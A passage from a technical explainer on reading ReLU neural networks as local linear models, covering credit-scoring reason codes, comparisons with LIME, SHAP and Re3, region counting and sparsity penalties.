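When each coefficient is multiplied by its input value, her card balance counts most against her and her income counts in her favour. Most of the balance's 2.7 points also count against the applicants who just passed, because they carry large balances too. Centring subtracts a reference value from each input before multiplying, which removes what she shares with them. Missed payments then count most against her, and her income counts slightly against her because it is below theirs. The prediction stays the same because the intercept changes from −3 to −1.88, the score of the reference applicant.

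The last column gives the reason codes for the rejection letter, using a method that the official commentary on Regulation B accepts. The letter would list missed payments first and the card balance second. The gap of 0.1 for income is probably too small to count as a principal reason.

Ranking inputs by their coefficients alone shows instead how much the score would move if an input changed. PiML's *ReLU Neural Network*, a documentation page for a Python toolbox that includes most of Aletheia, shows both rankings for one training example. After centring, the feature PAY_3 contributes most to the prediction, while PAY_1 still has the largest coefficient. An applicant needs the ranking by contribution to understand why she was refused, and the ranking by coefficient to see what to change.

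For a logistic regression, the centred contributions to η equal the SHAP values if the reference is the mean. This follows from Thackshanaramana (2026), *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, which states that the SHAP value of a feature in a linear model is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean.

In a ReLU network they can differ, because the reference applicant may be in another region. In the worked network, the input (2, 1) scores 7.5 and the reference (0, 3) scores 6.5, a difference of 1. The coefficients at (2, 1) give contributions of 5 × 2 = 10 and 3 × (−2) = −6, which total 4. The coefficients at (0, 3) give 8 and −8, which total 0, so neither set of coefficients gives the true difference.

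One fix is to follow a straight line from the reference to the input and use each region's coefficients for the part of the line inside it. The line crosses the border at (1.5, 1.5). The first part contributes 6 and −6, the second contributes 2.5 and −1.5, and the totals of 8.5 and −7.5 sum to 1. This is integrated gradients, which Picchiotti and Gori (2021) summarise in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network* as accumulating gradients along a path from a baseline. The explanation then depends on two formulas and on the choice of a straight path. A simpler option is to use the average of the approved applicants in the input's region as the reference, as in the table above. Because regions are convex, that average is always in the region, but this option fails if the region contains no approved applicants.

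### Summaries of many local models

A reviewer has to judge the whole model, so Sudjianto and colleagues add summaries of the unwrapped list. Their joint importance gives each feature a share between 0 and 1:

JI(x_j) = (1/T) Σ_P n_P (w̃_j^P)²

The sum runs over the occupied regions P, n_P is the number of training examples in region P, and w̃_j^P is the coefficient of feature j there. T is the total of these sums over all the features and the intercept, so the shares add up to 1. Regions with more examples count for more, as they should. Squaring removes the sign, so a feature with a coefficient of 2 for half the examples and −2 for the other half is as important as one with a coefficient of 2 throughout. The measure also uses coefficients rather than contributions, so it makes sense only for inputs on a common scale.

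The local linear profile shows information that is lost when the coefficients are squared. It plots a straight line for each local linear model against one feature. The slope of the line is the model's coefficient for that feature, and the line passes through zero at the feature's average value in the region. If the network has only one input, the regions are separate intervals and the lines follow each other from left to right. With several inputs, the regions overlap when seen along one feature, and the lines can cross.

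A parallel coordinate plot shows all the features together. Each feature has a vertical axis, and each local linear model is a line that joins its coefficients from axis to axis. If nearly all the lines are high on one axis, that feature raises the prediction in almost every region. Large coefficients of both signs point to a nonlinear effect or an interaction with another feature, and coefficients close to zero everywhere suggest that the modeller can drop the feature.

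A bank would use these plots mainly to check the signs of the coefficients. Sudjianto and colleagues unwrapped a home-lending network with two layers of five neurons into 62 local linear models. In the largest, a higher credit score lowered the risk of default and a larger loan relative to the house's value raised it, as lenders expect. The team interprets a feature as having an increasing effect if all its coefficients are positive. This interpretation is safe only in regions that contain training examples, because the feature could have a negative coefficient in other regions.

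The last diagnostic evaluates each local linear model twice, first on the examples in its own region and then on the whole training set. On simulated data with one ring of points inside another, the five largest local models had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.92 in their own regions but about 0.50, no better than chance, on the whole training set. Each model describes only one stretch of the circular boundary, so the network needs many of them to separate the two rings.

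The loan data gave the opposite result. The largest local model covered 2,303 loans and had an AUC of 0.791 on them, but 0.834 on the full training set. The whole network's AUC on that set was 0.848. Sudjianto and colleagues call this pattern "extraordinary extrapolation strength". The example in the PiML guide shows a larger gap, with 0.584 locally and 0.735 globally, and the guide concludes that a simpler model may be good enough.

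Part of the rise in AUC occurs because the full data set is easier to rank. Loans in one region resemble each other, while the full data set contains many pairs of a very safe and a very risky borrower. A formula can therefore have a higher AUC on all the data without being better suited to it. Comparing a formula with the whole network is more informative. On the loan data, one linear formula came within 0.014 of the network's AUC, which uses all 62 formulas.

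### OpenBox against LIME

Chu and colleagues set two criteria, exactness and consistency. The algebra guarantees exactness everywhere but consistency only within a region, so experiments matter more for consistency.

The team paired each of the same 600 test images per data set with its nearest neighbour and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists of coefficients. The similarity is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. For the local linear models, it was exactly 1 for the half of the pairs that shared a region. When the team sorted each method's similarities from highest to lowest, LIME's were lower at every rank. LIME draws new random variations for every image, so even two images in the same region get different explanations.

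In a third test, the team checked whether the explanations pick out the pixels that matter. They set an image's most heavily weighted pixels to zero and recorded how far the predicted probability moved and how many images changed class. For the same number of pixels, OpenBox's choices changed both measures more than LIME's did, on both data sets. The gap was wider for boots and bags, where the network's probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1 and so nearly flat that LIME had little slope to fit. LIME would probably have done better if the team had fitted it to the score η, which doesn't flatten out, so the test exaggerates OpenBox's advantage somewhat. LIME was also too slow to process all the images within 24 hours, so the team used samples of 600.

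### What Re3 adds

*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses the same algebra in a method called Re3 (ReLU Region Reasoning). Re3 computes the local linear model for each input, traces which neurons carry the signal, and averages the contributions into a ranking for the whole data set. The team tested it mainly on five public tabular data sets, using networks with one to three small hidden layers.

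Re3 converts contributions to the score into contributions to the predicted probability by multiplying them by the slope of the softmax function at that point. Barua and colleagues call the results exact, which is true of the score but misleading for the probability, because the slope holds only at the point itself and contributions computed from it don't add up to the prediction. For example, the applicant from the first scorecard has two missed payments and a default probability of about 8%. Her missed payments add 1.4 to the score. Multiplying this by the slope, p(1 − p) = 0.076, gives a contribution of 11 percentage points, which is more than her entire risk. Without the missed payments, her probability would fall by 6 points.

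The team also compared Re3's feature rankings with those of LIME and SHAP. On the iris data, which have four features, the rankings were identical in most cases. On a spam data set with 57 features, the rank correlation was 0.79 to 0.85 with SHAP but only 0.48 to 0.61 with LIME. Re3 calculates its rankings from the network's own weights, so it doesn't need support from two approximations, although Barua and colleagues treat agreement as evidence for it. The low correlations with LIME are better read as a warning about using LIME on data with many features.

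Their stability test supports the same conclusion. They explained 15 test examples 50 times with different random seeds and compared the rankings. The average correlation between runs was 0.51 to 0.94 for SHAP and 0.09 to 0.73 for LIME, depending on the data set, and 1 for Re3. Re3's result was certain in advance, because a fixed formula applied to a fixed network always returns the same answer. Repeatability is still a practical advantage for a lender who must be able to reproduce a rejection letter a year later.

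### Does an exact formula explain the decision?

The coefficients describe what happens inside a region but not why the input is there, which sometimes matters more. Picchiotti and Gori trained a network with six hidden neurons to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Its activation patterns divided the passengers into three groups. One consisted entirely of first-class women, 16% of all passengers, and the network predicted survival for all of them. The group's coefficients show, for example, that the score rises with age. But the network predicts survival for these women mainly because they are women travelling first class, which is what put them in the group. The group's coefficient for gender describes a difference between women and men, but the group contains no men to compare.

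Chu and colleagues address this by also interpreting the region's borders. Each border is a linear inequality, so its coefficients can be read in the same way, and many of the inequalities are redundant. In a network with sparse, non-negative weights that classified images of boots and bags, the largest region had only two non-redundant borders. The coefficients of one looked like an ankle boot and those of the other like a bag, and the region contained nearly all the images of both kinds. That is a real explanation, but the network had only ten hidden neurons. In a network with four layers of 40 neurons, a size that Sudjianto and colleagues used, a region has up to 160 inequalities, each with a coefficient for every input.

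The formula also holds only within its region, which matters to an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision. Re3 includes a measure of how far an input can move before it leaves its region. On the 30 test flowers of the iris data, with inputs in standard deviations, the median distance was 0.145 for the network with two hidden layers and 0.109 for the one with three. Only 7 of the flowers could move by 0.5 in any direction and keep their formula in the two-layer network, and only 2 could in the three-layer network.

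Re3 calculates these distances by dividing a neuron's weighted sum by the size of that neuron's own weights. This gives the distance in the original inputs for the first layer, but for later layers it gives the distance in the outputs of the previous layer. At (1.2, 0.5) in the worked network, the method gives a safe distance of 0.28, but the region ends at x₁ = 1, only 0.2 away. The correct calculation divides by the size of the neuron's coefficients on the original inputs. The unwrapping has already produced these coefficients.

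A defender can add that a single distance is too pessimistic, because it assumes a move in the worst direction. From the same point, x₁ can rise without limit and the formula still holds. The inequalities give an exact range for each feature, which is more useful to an applicant than one radius. The prediction also doesn't jump at a border, so the old formula becomes inaccurate only gradually beyond it.

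Correlated inputs are a harder problem. Suppose that x₂ is half of x₁ for every example in the region of (2, 1). Then 5x₁ + 3x₂, 6.5x₁ and 13x₂ give the same number for each example, and nothing in the data favours one formula over another. Picchiotti and Gori warn against simply reading the coefficients as feature importance when inputs are highly correlated or very numerous. Sudjianto and colleagues also note the problem, and refit the coefficients with a penalty after merging regions.

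Logistic regression, which banks have used for decades, has the same weakness, but a single region holds fewer examples with a narrower range of values, so the data determine its coefficients less precisely. A bank writing a rejection letter can rely on the fact that the network multiplies x₁ by 5, but the coefficients alone don't support the claim that x₁ matters more than x₂ for real borrowers.

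Exact coefficients can still mean little to a person, as with images, where each one belongs to a single pixel. Chu and colleagues found the coefficients for boots and bags as easy to understand as those of a logistic regression, with the ankle and heel standing out. For coats and pullovers, the network was more accurate than logistic regression (86.8% against 83.9%), but its coefficients were cluttered, so the researchers constrained the weights during training. They also argue that pixel coefficients help find errors. For example, one misclassified coat had a scattered mosaic pattern that overlapped more with the pixels typical of a pullover. Such explanations work because a person can view all 784 coefficients as a picture, which isn't possible for 784 columns of a spreadsheet.

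### Training the same network again

Retraining the network with a different random seed changes its starting weights, which can lead to different regions and coefficients. Logistic regression rarely has this problem, because its loss normally has a single minimum that training reaches from any starting point.

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that a classifier's predicted classes barely constrain its coefficients. For any yes-or-no classifier and almost any unrelated function, there is a second classifier that predicts the same classes but has the unrelated function's gradients everywhere except close to the decision boundary. The proof builds the second classifier by shifting the unrelated function up where the first predicts yes and down where it predicts no, which doesn't change the gradients. The theorem doesn't show that training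 ever produces such a pair, and two networks that gave every input the same score, not just the same class, would have the same coefficients.

Their experiments suggest the problem is common. On the German Credit data, models of similar accuracy had, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features in common. The team measured importance by input gradients, which are the local coefficients in a ReLU network. A lender who retrained such a network could send the same applicant a letter with mostly different reasons.

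Explanations of other kinds of network also vary with the model's seed. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that 40–60% of the most important units in text models differed between seeds. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) comes closest to the test missing from Re3's stability experiment. For 100 students in each of four online courses, it varied either the model's seed or the explanation method's seed, five times each. Changing the model's seed moved the importance scores much more, so removing randomness from the explanation, as Re3 does, removes the smaller part of the variation.

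The explanation of a prediction also depends on the type of model. Thackshanaramana compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, with 93,510 comparisons across 24 data sets. In 35.4% of them, the SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Disagreement was greatest between different types of model, such as trees and linear models. Models of the same type mostly agreed, although Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the paper's theory doesn't explain some of the variation between neural networks.

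One remedy is to combine several networks. Black and colleagues report that, on their main measures, simple ensembles doubled the agreement between explanations on average. If the lender averages the scores of ten ReLU networks, the result is still exactly linear around almost every input. But its regions are the overlaps of the regions of all ten networks, so there are likely to be many more of them, which makes the list of formulas longer.

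The defenders' best reply is that an explanation has to describe the model that made the decision. Regulation B requires the factors the lender actually scored, even if another network would have scored others. That reply is enough to justify the letter to the applicant, but a validator also has to decide whether the model is sound. If two equally accurate networks disagree on most of the leading features, neither set of coefficients is good evidence about what makes borrowers default. A validator can check for such disagreement by training the network several times and comparing the coefficients for the same applicants. Comparing the activation patterns directly would be pointless, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary.

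## How many local models a network contains

The worked network has nine regions, few enough to list in a short table. A network with a few hundred neurons can have more regions than anyone could list. Most of them don't matter to a reviewer, because no real case falls in them. But the regions that do contain real cases can be nearly as numerous as the training examples, and then the network's formulas explain very little.

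### The maximum for one hidden layer

With two inputs, the border of each first-layer neuron is a straight line, so n neurons can divide the plane into as many regions as n lines can. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) applies the old geometrical problem of counting these regions to neural networks.

Suppose we draw the lines one at a time. The first line makes two regions. The second crosses the first at one point, which divides the new line into two parts. Each part cuts an existing region in two, so the second line adds two regions. The third line crosses two earlier lines and adds three, and so on. Five lines make 1 + (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 16 regions, and 40 lines make 821. There are fewer if some lines are parallel or three of them meet at one point.

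For n neurons and d inputs the maximum is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. With 40 neurons and 2 inputs this is 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 again. With 40 neurons and 35 inputs it is about 1.1 trillion, which is almost every one of the 2⁴⁰ conceivable activation patterns.

A one-layer network with random weights and biases almost always reaches this maximum, because two borders are almost never parallel and three almost never cross at the same point.

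### How depth multiplies regions

The first layer can send several parts of the input space to the same values. Any second-layer border that passes through those values then appears in each of those parts.

The simplest case has one input between 0 and 1 and two neurons per layer:

t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½)

The function t(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. It folds the interval in half, so each output between 0 and 1 comes from two inputs. Feeding t(x) into a second copy of the same layer gives two peaks and four straight pieces, and a third copy gives eight pieces. Ten such layers produce 1,024 pieces with 20 neurons, while a single layer of 20 neurons produces at most 21.

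Montúfar's theorem, from *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), extends the folding to any number of inputs. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, states it for L hidden layers with n₁, …, n_L neurons, each at least as wide as the number of inputs d. The maximum number of regions is then at least

⌊n₁/d⌋^d × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋^d × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d)]

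where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Four layers of 40 neurons with two inputs can have at least 400 × 400 × 400 × 821 regions, or about 52.5 billion. The same 160 neurons in a single layer have at most 12,881.

With one input, the theorem gives at least 2.62 million pieces for four layers of 40 units, close to the upper limit of 2.83 million. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove this limit in *Expressivity Saturation*, where they show that a ReLU network has at most (n₁ + 1) × … × (n_L + 1) pieces along any straight line through the input space.

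### Why trained networks stay far below the maximum

Folding requires precise weights. If the first layer's output in the example above peaked at 0.4 instead of 1, it would never reach the second layer's bend at ½, and the second layer would add no pieces.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, turned this observation into a theorem about networks with random weights. With one input, a neuron creates a border each time its weighted sum crosses zero. For one neuron to create many borders, its sum has to swing up and down many times, and its bias has to sit at the level where the swings happen. Random weights of ordinary size rarely produce either. When there are more neurons than inputs, the average number of regions per unit of volume is therefore at most

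(T × number of neurons)^d / d!

where T depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases. The number of layers doesn't appear. A further argument, less rigorous, suggests that a deep network has on average about as many regions in total as a one-layer network with the same number of neurons. For 160 neurons and two inputs, that is about 12,800 instead of 52.5 billion.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that T stays small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions in trained networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they counted along two-dimensional slices through the space of images. The number started near the predicted value, dipped slightly and then recovered over 20 passes through the data. They also trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task on which extra regions should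 help. The prediction for 96 neurons is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. Training increased the number of regions, especially when there was more to memorise, but the number stayed within a small multiple of its initial value.

A network can have far fewer regions than the maximum and still have a huge number of them, so these results are less helpful for understanding a network than they are often taken to be. With 160 neurons and 35 inputs, the one-layer formula gives about 3 × 10³⁵ regions. No data set is large enough to have points in most of them, so a reader has far fewer local models to examine.

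### Possible regions, occupied regions and distinct formulas

A network's possible regions are all those that some input could fall in. Its occupied regions are those that contain at least one example from a given data set, so 1,600 examples can occupy at most 1,600 regions. Two regions may share a formula, so there can be fewer distinct linear functions than possible or occupied regions. The network in the worked example has nine possible regions but seven distinct functions. The five inputs in the unwrapping example occupied three regions.

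Researchers use more than the two definitions of a linear region mentioned earlier. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six, which differ, for example, over whether a region must be convex or connected. In one of their examples, a network with six hidden neurons has from three to seven regions, depending on the definition. They also trace several errors in published papers to confusion between definitions.

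A reviewer's list of formulas will usually be about as long whether it has one entry per region or one per distinct function. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for all but unusual weights, most regions have different coefficients. The main exception is when a whole layer switches off, which makes the output constant. Some methods merge regions after training because two formulas can still be nearly the same.

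### Four networks unwrapped

Sudjianto and colleagues unwrapped networks trained on four data sets. Two are simulated: a noisy wave with one input and the ring of points inside another ring described earlier. The other two are Boston house prices and credit data from FICO, the credit-scoring company. They used 80% of each data set for training.

| Data set | Inputs | Training examples | Hidden layers | Local linear models | Single-example or single-class regions |
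|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 1 | 1,600 | 4 of 40 neurons | 64 | not reported |
| Circles | 2 | 1,600 | 4 of 40 neurons | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston housing | 13 | about 400 | 2 of 20 neurons | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO credit | 35 | about 7,900 | 4 of 40 neurons | 7,423 | 98.2% |

The wave network predicted well using only 64 pieces, with an average of 25 examples in each, though it could have had more than two million. Its mean squared error on test data was 0.0117, close to the 0.01 variance of the noise the researchers had added, which is the lowest error any model could be expected to reach.

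The FICO network has 7,423 formulas, almost as many as it has training examples. It predicts fairly well, with an AUC of 0.798 on test data and 0.833 on training data, but a list of formulas that long is hard to use as an explanation.

If each of the 7,423 regions contains at least one of the roughly 7,900 applicants, then at least 6,900 regions contain exactly one. Only 1.8% of the regions, or about 130, contain both good and bad outcomes. The other regions take up at least one applicant each, so these 130 can hold no more than about 600 applicants. Sudjianto and colleagues left single-applicant and single-class regions out of their parallel coordinate plot for this network, so the plot describes how the model treats at most about 8% of applicants.

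The percentages in the table are less worrying for the other data sets. On Boston housing, 52.9% of the regions amounts to 82 regions, which together hold only a fifth of the data if each has one example. On the circles data, some regions may contain a single class because they lie well inside one ring.

The FICO applicants are scattered across many regions because two applicants share a region only if each of the 160 neurons is active for both or inactive for both. If each neuron had a 5% chance of separating a given pair, independently of the others, the pair would have a 60% chance of sharing a region in a network with ten neurons and about a 0.03% chance in one with 160. Real neurons aren't independent, but adding neurons still makes a shared region less likely, which helps explain why the home-lending network, with only ten neurons, had 62 local models. An L1 penalty on the weights works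 partly by leaving fewer neurons that can separate applicants.

This also affects applicants who weren't in the training data. The Good–Turing estimate takes the chance that a new applicant falls in a region with no training example to be the share of training applicants who were alone in their region. For the FICO network, it suggests a chance of nearly nine in ten. The estimate is rough, because training fitted the regions to the old applicants. Still, a bank that reviewed all 7,423 formulas before using this network would have reviewed very few of the formulas it then applied to new applicants.

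### Coefficients from a single example

Sudjianto and colleagues question the reliability of the local models in these small regions, and consider their local interpretation methods applicable only to regions above a minimum size. These models can be unreliable even though their coefficients are exact, because a model that matches the network exactly may still describe the data poorly.

Suppose an outcome rises by 2 for each unit of x, plus some noise, and three examples with x = 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 have outcomes 2.3, 2.0 and 2.6. If a network fits all three perfectly, its predictions must fall by an average of 3 per unit between the first two examples and rise by an average of 6 per unit between the last two. At least one of its local models between the first two examples therefore has a coefficient of −3 or below. That coefficient correctly describes how the network's prediction changes with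 x there, but its negative sign comes from the noise, and the underlying outcome still rises with x.

In a region with one applicant, a wrong local formula can't be detected from the data. One applicant supplies one equation, while a formula with 35 inputs has 36 unknowns, so infinitely many formulas give her the same score, including some that count income in her favour and some that count it against her. A region where every applicant repaid has a similar problem. The local AUC is undefined there because there are no defaulters to compare them with.

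All 6,401 of the FICO network's weights and biases were estimated from the whole training set, so even the formula for a region with one applicant depends on the other applicants. The network's 7,423 formulas contain more than 267,000 coefficients and intercepts, so most of these numbers can't vary freely. Neighbouring formulas also have to agree at their shared border. If the coefficients change little from one region to the next, the formula for a region with one applicant may reflect a trend that hundreds of applicants support. A small number of examples in a region is therefore a warning that the reviewer has to check by comparing the region with its neighbours, which is a lot of work with thousands of regions in 35 dimensions.

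### Counting and listing every region

Unwrapping lists only occupied regions. A validator might reasonably want a list of all regions, including those that next year's applicants could fall in. Stargalla and colleagues show that even counting the regions can be infeasible.

For one hidden layer, counting the local models exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a large logic puzzle. This is consistent with the simple formula above, which is exact only when the borders have no special alignment. In the proof's hard cases, the borders are aligned because each neuron subtracts one input from another and has no bias. Sparse weights make some kinds of alignment more common. For instance, two neurons that use only income as input have parallel borders.

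With two hidden layers, it is NP-hard to decide whether the function has more than one linear piece. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each input stands for a statement that may be true (1) or false (0), so the possible answers are the corners of a cube. The network returns zero everywhere except for a small bump around each corner that solves the puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the function is zero throughout and has one piece. Finding out whether there is a bump amounts to solving the puzzle, and with 35 statements there are 34 billion corners. (Counted by activation pattern, the question is trivial, since any first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight makes at least two regions.)

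Checking whether two networks with two or more hidden layers compute the same function is also intractable in general, and this corollary matters more to a bank than the count does. A modeller who simplifies a network can't expect a fast, general method to certify that the new version agrees with the old one on every input. These are worst-case results, though, and a particular small network may be easy to check.

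*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gets around the problem by listing only the regions inside a bounded, flat-sided set of inputs, such as a box with a minimum and a maximum for each feature. The program starts from a point in the box and finds the first-layer neurons whose borders cross the box. It works out the region around the starting point, steps across each side of that region into its neighbours, and continues until it finds no new ones. Then it repeats the search inside each region for the next layer. Every step is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that software solves quickly. Wei and colleagues prove that the search finds every region, because any two regions inside a convex set are linked by a chain of neighbours. Sampling random inputs tends to miss small regions, including those near the decision boundary.

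The amount of computation depends mostly on the number of inputs. In the worst case, the number of linear programs for one layer is roughly the number of neurons times the number of regions. With 40 neurons, the first layer alone needs about 33,000 linear programs for two inputs and 44 trillion for 35. Listing every local model in the FICO network is therefore impractical. A lender could still use the method on a small box around one applicant, or let two of her features vary and hold the other 33 fixed. This would show every formula that applies to her within a realistic range of changes.

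### How the number changes with training and the task

Hanin and Rolnick found that harder tasks produced modestly more regions, except when there was too much to memorise, in which case training failed and the increase disappeared. Qi and colleagues studied difficult tasks more closely by giving small networks growing numbers of randomly labelled points and listing every region within a bounded area after training. The networks had markedly fewer regions after training on harder tasks, although the same architecture could have produced as many as it did on easier ones. In the hardest cases, this drop often came with a failure to form a useful decision boundary.

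A network that has learned nothing can have a very short list of formulas, so a region count means little without the network's accuracy.

The number of regions also depends on the training objective. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, trained the same architecture in several ways and counted regions on a two-dimensional slice near the data. On MNIST, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and an accuracy of 88.0%. A network trained with SimCLR, which learns without labels by giving similar outputs to two altered versions of the same picture, had 4,297 regions and an accuracy of 83.5%. On pictures of clothing, the classifier had 78,178 regions and an accuracy of 80.1%, while the SimCLR network had 8,080 regions and an accuracy of 75.7%.

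Muthivhi and van Zyl describe these accuracies as comparable, although they differ by more than four points. They also make a fairer comparison on MNIST. A network trained with labels by a related method had about 7,200 regions when its accuracy was 83.7%, so SimCLR had about 40% fewer at roughly equal accuracy. They attribute this to SimCLR encouraging similar pictures to share activation patterns, which merges their regions. SimCLR was not designed to make networks readable, but a modeller who wants fewer regions can build that aim directly into the loss.

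## Constraining the weights: sparsity and fixed signs

A small change to one weight usually leaves the number of regions exactly the same. The count therefore has no useful gradient, and gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Most modellers penalise the weights instead and rely on the regions to follow. With an L1 penalty, the loss for n training examples becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, η(xᵢ)) + λ Σₗ Σⱼₖ |Wⱼₖ⁽ˡ⁾|

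where ℓ is the squared error or the cross-entropy for one example, and the last two sums run over every weight in every layer.

The opening section showed with two isolated weights that an L1 penalty produces exact zeros and an L2 penalty doesn't. In a network, whether a weight stays at zero depends on the slope of the data loss there, which we call g. Moving the weight a small distance ε in the downhill direction lowers the data loss by about |g|ε and raises the L1 penalty by λε. If |g| is smaller than λ, the move raises the total loss, so the weight stays at zero. An L2 penalty rises by only λε², which is negligible next to |g|ε when ε is small, so the weight leaves zero unless g is exactly zero.

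Ordinary gradient descent tends to overshoot zero, leaving weights that are being pushed towards it slightly above or below. To get exact zeros, the software has to shrink each weight by a fixed amount per step and stop at zero, or delete the smallest weights after training. Exact zeros matter for the regions because a neuron's state depends only on the sign of its weighted sum, so without a bias, a neuron with weights of 0.00001 has the same border as one with weights of 1.

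### How zero weights remove borders

A first-layer neuron with two inputs computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. If w₂ becomes zero, the neuron's border is a threshold on x₁ alone, such as an income of 40,000, which is easier to read than a slanted line. If w₁ also becomes zero, z equals b for every input, so the neuron never switches. Its border disappears, and each pair of regions it separated merges into one.

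Zeros in a neuron's outgoing weights can instead make two local formulas identical. In the worked network, the first neuron computes z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and passes its output to the second layer with weights 1 and −1. If both weights become zero, then u₁ = h₂ − 1 and u₂ = 2h₂. The formulas for (2, 1) and (0, 3), which were 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 5.5 and 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.5, both become 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.5. The prediction at (2, 1) falls from 7.5 to 6.5.

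Unwrapping would still list two local models, with the strings 1111 and 0111, because the first neuron still switches at x₁ = x₂ even though nothing depends on it any more. The network now has six activation regions instead of nine, but only three formulas: 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.5 where x₁ + x₂ is above 2, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5 where it is between 1 and 2, and 0.5 below that. Deleting the first neuron reduces the number of regions to three as well.

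Further training can have the same effect as deleting a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. The neuron's incoming weights don't affect the predictions, so only the penalty acts on them, and they shrink to zero too. If training stops before that, the modeller should delete the neuron before counting regions.

A feature drops out of every local model when no path of nonzero weights connects it to the output, because each coefficient is a sum of path products. A modeller can check this for all regions at once by adding up the absolute path products. If the total is zero, the coefficient is zero everywhere. For x₁ in the worked network, the products 2, −1, 2 and 2 give a total of 7, so its coefficient can't be larger than 7 in any region, occupied or not (the largest is 5). Zeros in the unwrapped list are weaker evidence that a feature is disconnected, since they may come from neurons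 that are off or from products that cancel.

A neuron can also stop switching before its weights reach zero. In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) call a neuron stable if its weighted sum keeps the same sign for every permitted input. One way to test this is to calculate the sum's highest and lowest possible values. If each input ranges from 0 to 1, the difference between them is the sum of the neuron's absolute weights, which an L1 penalty shrinks. When this difference is smaller than the absolute value of the bias, the neuron can't switch. For example, z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 changes sign within this input range, but if both weights shrink to 0.4, z₂ is never above −0.2 and the neuron is always off. Penalising the weights but not the biases therefore moves borders outside the data before removing them. According to *Optimization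 with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026), earlier experiments confirmed that an L1 penalty can increase the number of stable neurons.

### Why fewer weights need not mean fewer regions

The penalty is only loosely related to the number of regions. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function and regions unchanged, because max(0, 10z) = 10 max(0, z), but it changes the penalty. For the second neuron of the worked network, the sum of the absolute weights rises from 5 (2 incoming and 3 outgoing) to 20.3. With a factor of 1.2 instead of 10, it falls to 4.9. Plate and colleagues (2025) propose a way to rescale trained networks that lowers the L1 penalty without changing the function.

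The number of regions also depends on which weights become zero. As the previous section showed, 40 first-layer neurons with two inputs can create up to 821 regions. If half of their 80 weights become zero, so that 20 neurons use only x₁ and 20 use only x₂, the borders form a grid of up to 21 × 21 = 441 regions. If the 40 zeros instead remove 20 neurons completely, the other 20 create at most 211. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases if the remaining weights have the same total absolute value. Plate and colleagues similarly object that pruning, which deletes small weights or whole neurons after training, makes a network smaller but doesn't explicitly address the geometry of its regions.

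*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures the average density of borders around a data set. It proves two upper limits on this density, one that depends on how large the weights must be to produce the function and one that depends on the ranks of the weight matrices. Small weights therefore limit the number of borders near the data, though the actual number may be far below the limit. Large weights don't imply many borders, as the rescaling example shows.

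### Penalty strengths in practice

Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, tried a range of penalty strengths on the two-circles data and plotted the accuracy and the number of local models for each. The earlier network, trained without a penalty, had 530 local models. At the strength they chose, "10+" non-trivial ones remained, which together approximated the circular boundary reasonably well. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because the 530 include trivial ones, which give a constant output.

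A number around ten makes sense geometrically. The rings have radii of 1 and 0.8, so the best boundary is roughly a circle of radius 0.9. A ten-sided polygon with its corners on that circle stays within 0.05 of it, while the noise in the data has a standard deviation of 0.1. More sides would hardly improve the predictions, so most of the 530 local models were unnecessary. But a simple boundary in two dimensions is an easy case, so the experiment gives little idea of what a penalty would do for the FICO network, which has 35 inputs.

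PiML includes the penalty in its standard training procedure. Its guide recommends starting with a relatively large network, since a small one may predict poorly, and then simplifying it with the penalty. The penalty applies to the weights but not to the biases. Its default strength is 0.00001, and the guide's example uses 0.0002, 20 times the default. The guide says that a stronger penalty "tends" to leave fewer local models, but the link is loose, so this isn't guaranteed.

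The effect of these strengths depends on the scale of the loss. If a network has 2,000 weights with an average size of 0.1, the penalty in the formula above is 0.002 at the default strength and 0.04 at the higher one. Both are small compared with a cross-entropy of 0.5 but large compared with a mean squared error of 0.0007. A modeller therefore has to try several strengths on each data set.

The mean squared error of 0.0007 comes from PiML's *ReLU DNN Regression (Friedman)*, which uses a standard simulated regression problem. The network has two layers of 40 neurons and was trained with a penalty strength of 0.0002. It explains 97% of the variance in the test data and has 35 local models for 1,600 training examples. The six largest regions contain 62% of the examples. The eleven smallest have fewer than ten examples each and under 2% in total, and three of them have only one.

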